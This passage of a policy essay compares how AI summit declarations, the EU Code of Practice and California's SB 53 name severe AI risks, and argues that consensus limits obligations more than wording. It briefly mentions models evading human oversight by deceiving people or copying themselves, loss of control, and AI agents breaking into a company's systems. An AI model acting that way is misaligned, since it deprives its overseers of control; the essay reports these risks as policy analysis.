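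The leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on safety but named no severe risk. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two. One was that a model could help terrorists or other non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was that a model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

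The ministers' text was more alarming than the leaders', even though more parties had to agree to it. The kind of document explains this better than the number of parties. The leaders were stating general priorities, while the ministers wanted practical steps, which are difficult to write without saying what they are meant to prevent.

The ministers also wrote that a model might have a "propensity" to evade oversight. This wording restored much of the idea that negotiators had removed at Bletchley six months earlier. Of the 27 countries, 25 had been at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had also been there but were on neither Seoul list.

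China's absence may have made agreement easier. But China's own framework mentioned the danger of losing control four months later, so China probably did not object to the idea itself. It might have been less willing to work out common limits with its rivals. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

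### Paris, February 2025

France called its event the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change of name as a move from an exclusive focus on safety towards adopting AI.

The final text of the Paris statement had less safety content than two earlier drafts. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reported in December on a draft that envisioned a global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the network of national AI safety institutes. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) later compared an early draft with the final text. In the early draft, the signatories committed to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text, they only "note" those promises and do not mention the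 safety institutes.

Transformer's *Leaked* prints the full draft of 30 January, which already uses the weaker verb and does not mention the institutes. The changes therefore came at least 11 days before the summit opened. The draft also omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

The statement's many references to diversity, inclusivity and sustainability make American pressure a less likely explanation, although Donald Trump had returned to office on 20 January. People quoted by Transformer expected the new administration to reject those references, so drafters trimming the text to suit Washington would probably have removed them first.

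The organisers' views explain the cuts better. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, delegates heard much the same in the opening address, while other organisations presented companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. RUSI adds that discussion of present harms was also muted.

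Jessica Galissaire, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2025), said that when so many countries draft a text together, they look for the smallest common denominator and often end up with platitudes. Her explanation fits the vague language about jobs and energy better than it fits the missing thresholds, because ministers from 27 countries had already agreed to work on thresholds.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A British government spokesperson cited concerns about national security and global governance, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. If the organisers hoped that leaving out severe risks would attract more signatures, it did not secure these two, which were among the most important.

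### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit declaration drew the widest agreement and contained the least about danger. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The text does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". The passage closest to the subject recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and recommends voluntary, industry-led measures.

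*AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, the "Trusted AI Commons". The declaration also omits the term "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. DGA Group attributes such changes to external pressure but does not say who applied it.

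The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, circulated to member states, that is almost identical to the final text. The draft is dated 10 February, so negotiators had chosen the name "Trusted AI Commons" more than a week before the summit ended.

This case supports the consent explanation better than Paris does. Negotiators removed a word linked to safety and a word the Trump administration disliked, and the United States signed. Brookings (2026) infers that the US government may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance of AI.

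India had its own reasons for the emphasis, however. It wanted the summit to deal with access to AI in poorer countries, and DGA Group notes that safety was not a core theme. At side events, specialists discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The text might have had little about catastrophe even if India had written it alone.

Britain's signature in New Delhi is also hard to reconcile with its stated objection to the Paris text in 2025, since the New Delhi text has even less about national security or global governance. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits. A government minister denied in 2025 that Britain was siding with Washington, and two decisions are too few to prove that it was.

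### Paris, November 2026

France returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in full, agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They wanted it to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, "including loss of control".

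Developers also committed to having a way to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The declaration names loss of control, so a later official could not easily mistake the purpose of this duty.

Other commitments are weaker. Developers support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody set a common limit on acceptable risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

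Far fewer governments signed than in New Delhi. The United States and China did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The declaration therefore includes three of the most important American developers without their government's signature. A company's signature can partly replace a state's, but only if the company is willing to sign.

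The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version of the declaration adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

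The Dutch version also includes "verification" in a list of urgent priorities, and the Canadian one does not. Verification generally means checking that parties do what they promised, so it is one of the few listed priorities that could later embarrass a signatory. The two pages do not show whether someone added the word to one version or removed it from the other.

Macron was president for both Paris texts, so a change of president does not explain the difference between them. In February 2025 his envoy called catastrophic risks science fiction, and in November 2026 Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security". In between, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York-based company with French founders that signed the declaration. The second meeting was also much smaller, with around 50 people taking part by video. The new incidents and the smaller group could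 each have made stronger wording possible, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Reports and principles that states did not have to sign

Some texts do not need governments' agreement because their writers do not speak for governments. At Bletchley, Britain announced a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. According to MLex, 96 scientists worked on the 2025 edition. Governments nominated experts to advise on it, but Bengio and the writers decided its content.

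The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that current systems cannot yet cause a loss of control, and that experts disagree about how likely it is in the next several years. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm could be so large.

Bengio's report gave a reason or a degree of confidence for each position and explained how loss of control might happen, which the EU group did not do in its sceptical footnote. This was easier for the report because it summarised research, so a sceptic could check whether it described the sceptical view correctly without having to endorse the opposite one. It also made no policy recommendations that anyone would have to comply with.

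A report with so little authority is easy to ignore. According to RUSI, the Paris organisers relegated discussion of the 2025 edition to a back room. Hersey reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told Bengio it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of the 400 pages in Chinese.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its own scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. If the Assembly had insisted on consensus, as it usually does, the United States could have blocked the appointments. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, summarises what followed at the UN in September. The panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must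 stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the United States and China set up a channel for talks about the risks and benefits of AI later that week, and President Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control. Their absence from the Paris list in November is therefore poor evidence that they thought the danger imaginary. They may prefer to deal with each other, where neither has to accept rules that smaller countries helped to write.

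In December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, went further than any of the summits had when it published ten principles for AI at an event hosted by King Charles III. The principles call on developers to address "potential existential risks" and require people to remain in control because the "stakes are ultimate", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

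Invited people from technology companies, government and academia worked out the principles in confidential discussions, and none of them was signing for a state. The EU group's members had been selected too, but could not agree on much milder language, so invitation alone does not explain why the Ditchley participants agreed on stronger language. The Ditchley participants had come to meetings about responsible AI when several of the industry's leaders were calling for a slowdown. Unlike the EU group, they were also not writing text that would be copied into a future law.

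### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, falls between guidelines and law. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing the Code gives them an accepted way to show that they do.

Independent experts wrote the Code over about ten months, with comments from around 1,000 participants. No company, campaign group or government could remove a sentence by objecting to it. Participants could only try to persuade the experts, though companies could also refuse to sign, as Meta did.

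The experts changed the list of risks considerably between drafts:

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation of people | Listed | Listed, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of the definition of loss of control |
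| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Not listed; companies consider risks to fundamental rights case by case |

The Code's drafters kept the catastrophic risks and demoted a present harm. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was becoming optional. Critics who worry that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to discrimination have a better example in this Code than in any of the summit declarations.

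The experts' reason came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination is not specific to those capabilities, because a much simpler model can discriminate against job applicants. Other parts of the Act deal with hiring software, so the argument is about which part should cover discrimination. It does not fully answer the critics, since a model that millions of people use can spread a bias much further than one employer's software can.

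The experts classed models that improve themselves or create other models on their own as a loss-of-control risk. Developers who sign the Code must therefore assess much the same danger that the EU group had reduced to a footnote.

### California's number

California's legislators attached numbers to the word "catastrophic". Under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

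- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The model must also have caused the harm in one of three ways. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

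This threshold is far below extinction. An attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet it, so a sceptic about superintelligence can accept the definition without agreeing that machines could take over. The definition is also easier to apply than NIST's undefined "catastrophic risks".

The definition counts each incident separately. If a model contributes to five separate attacks that each kill or seriously injure 40 people, there are 200 victims, but no attack passes the threshold. The definition therefore excludes the kind of gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes as accumulative risk. It would also exclude a scheme like Robodebt.

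The duties are modest. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. The law does not require a company to stop developing a model that the company considers dangerous.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. Majorities in both houses passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. So a single objector could still block the stronger duties despite majority voting. The next year's law still named catastrophic risk, but Newsom could sign it partly because it required much less.

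### Consent, hosts and events

| Text | Who agreed | Severe risks named | Request or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm | Cooperate and study the risks |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Cooperate on safety research |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Weapons; evading oversight | Work out thresholds |
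| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | None | Note earlier promises |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations | None | Voluntary initiatives |
| Paris, November 2026 | Six to nine countries, nine or ten companies | Weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Be able to shut models down |
| Ditchley, 2026 | Invited participants | "Potential existential risks" | Keep people in control |
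| EU Code, 2025 | Independent experts, then the Commission | Four listed risks | Assess and reduce them |
| SB 53, 2025 | A legislature and a governor | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Publish plans and report incidents |

The number of parties to a declaration predicts its wording poorly. If each party had a 5% chance of objecting to a clause on severe risk, the clause would survive 57% of the time among the 11 parties to the Seoul leaders' declaration and 24% of the time among the 28 parties to the ministers' statement. But only the ministers' statement had such a clause. The Bletchley Declaration is an even clearer exception to the pattern of more parties making a clause less likely, because its parties included both the United States and China.

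The host's priorities fit the summits better. Britain wanted governments to acknowledge the risk of catastrophe in 2023, and they did. The French organisers of 2025 thought the subject fanciful, India wanted to talk about development, and Macron had changed his emphasis by November 2026. Sunak's campaign and Bouverot's remark both came before the declarations, so the evidence of the hosts' priorities doesn't come only from the texts those priorities are meant to explain. A host also writes the first draft and chooses whom to invite.

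The host of a summit usually chooses both the participants and the remit, so their effects are difficult to separate. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* observes that Bletchley and Seoul had both a tight focus on safety and limited participation. The EU Code shows the effect of the remit more clearly, because legislators had fixed its subject before the experts began work. Experts asked to list the systemic risks of advanced models would have had to justify leaving out loss of control, whereas a group covering all of AI ethics can omit it without explanation.

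Recent events help explain the timing of Bletchley, a year after ChatGPT, and of the second Paris declaration, but not the decline in attention to risk between them. AI became much more capable from 2023 to early 2026, while the summit texts went from discussing catastrophe to not mentioning risk. China strengthened its framework over part of the same period. Technical progress alone does not seem to be enough to make governments address these risks, and they may respond more to a specific incident.

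The need for every signatory's consent appears to limit the obligations in a document more than the risks it can name. Governments with opposed interests could all sign the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the word "catastrophic", because it committed them to almost nothing. The firmest duties come from the EU and California, where a majority or an authority could decide, and from a small group in Paris whose members had chosen to join. Even these duties don't include a shared limit on risk.

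The G20 summit in Manchester in 2027 will be a harder test. Britain takes over the group's presidency that January, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the summit. The host wants the subject covered and the incidents are recent, but the United States and China are both members. If the leaders agree only on a warning, the result would resemble Bletchley. A duty that binds American and Chinese developers would be strong evidence that the need for consensus is less of an obstacle than the earlier texts suggest.
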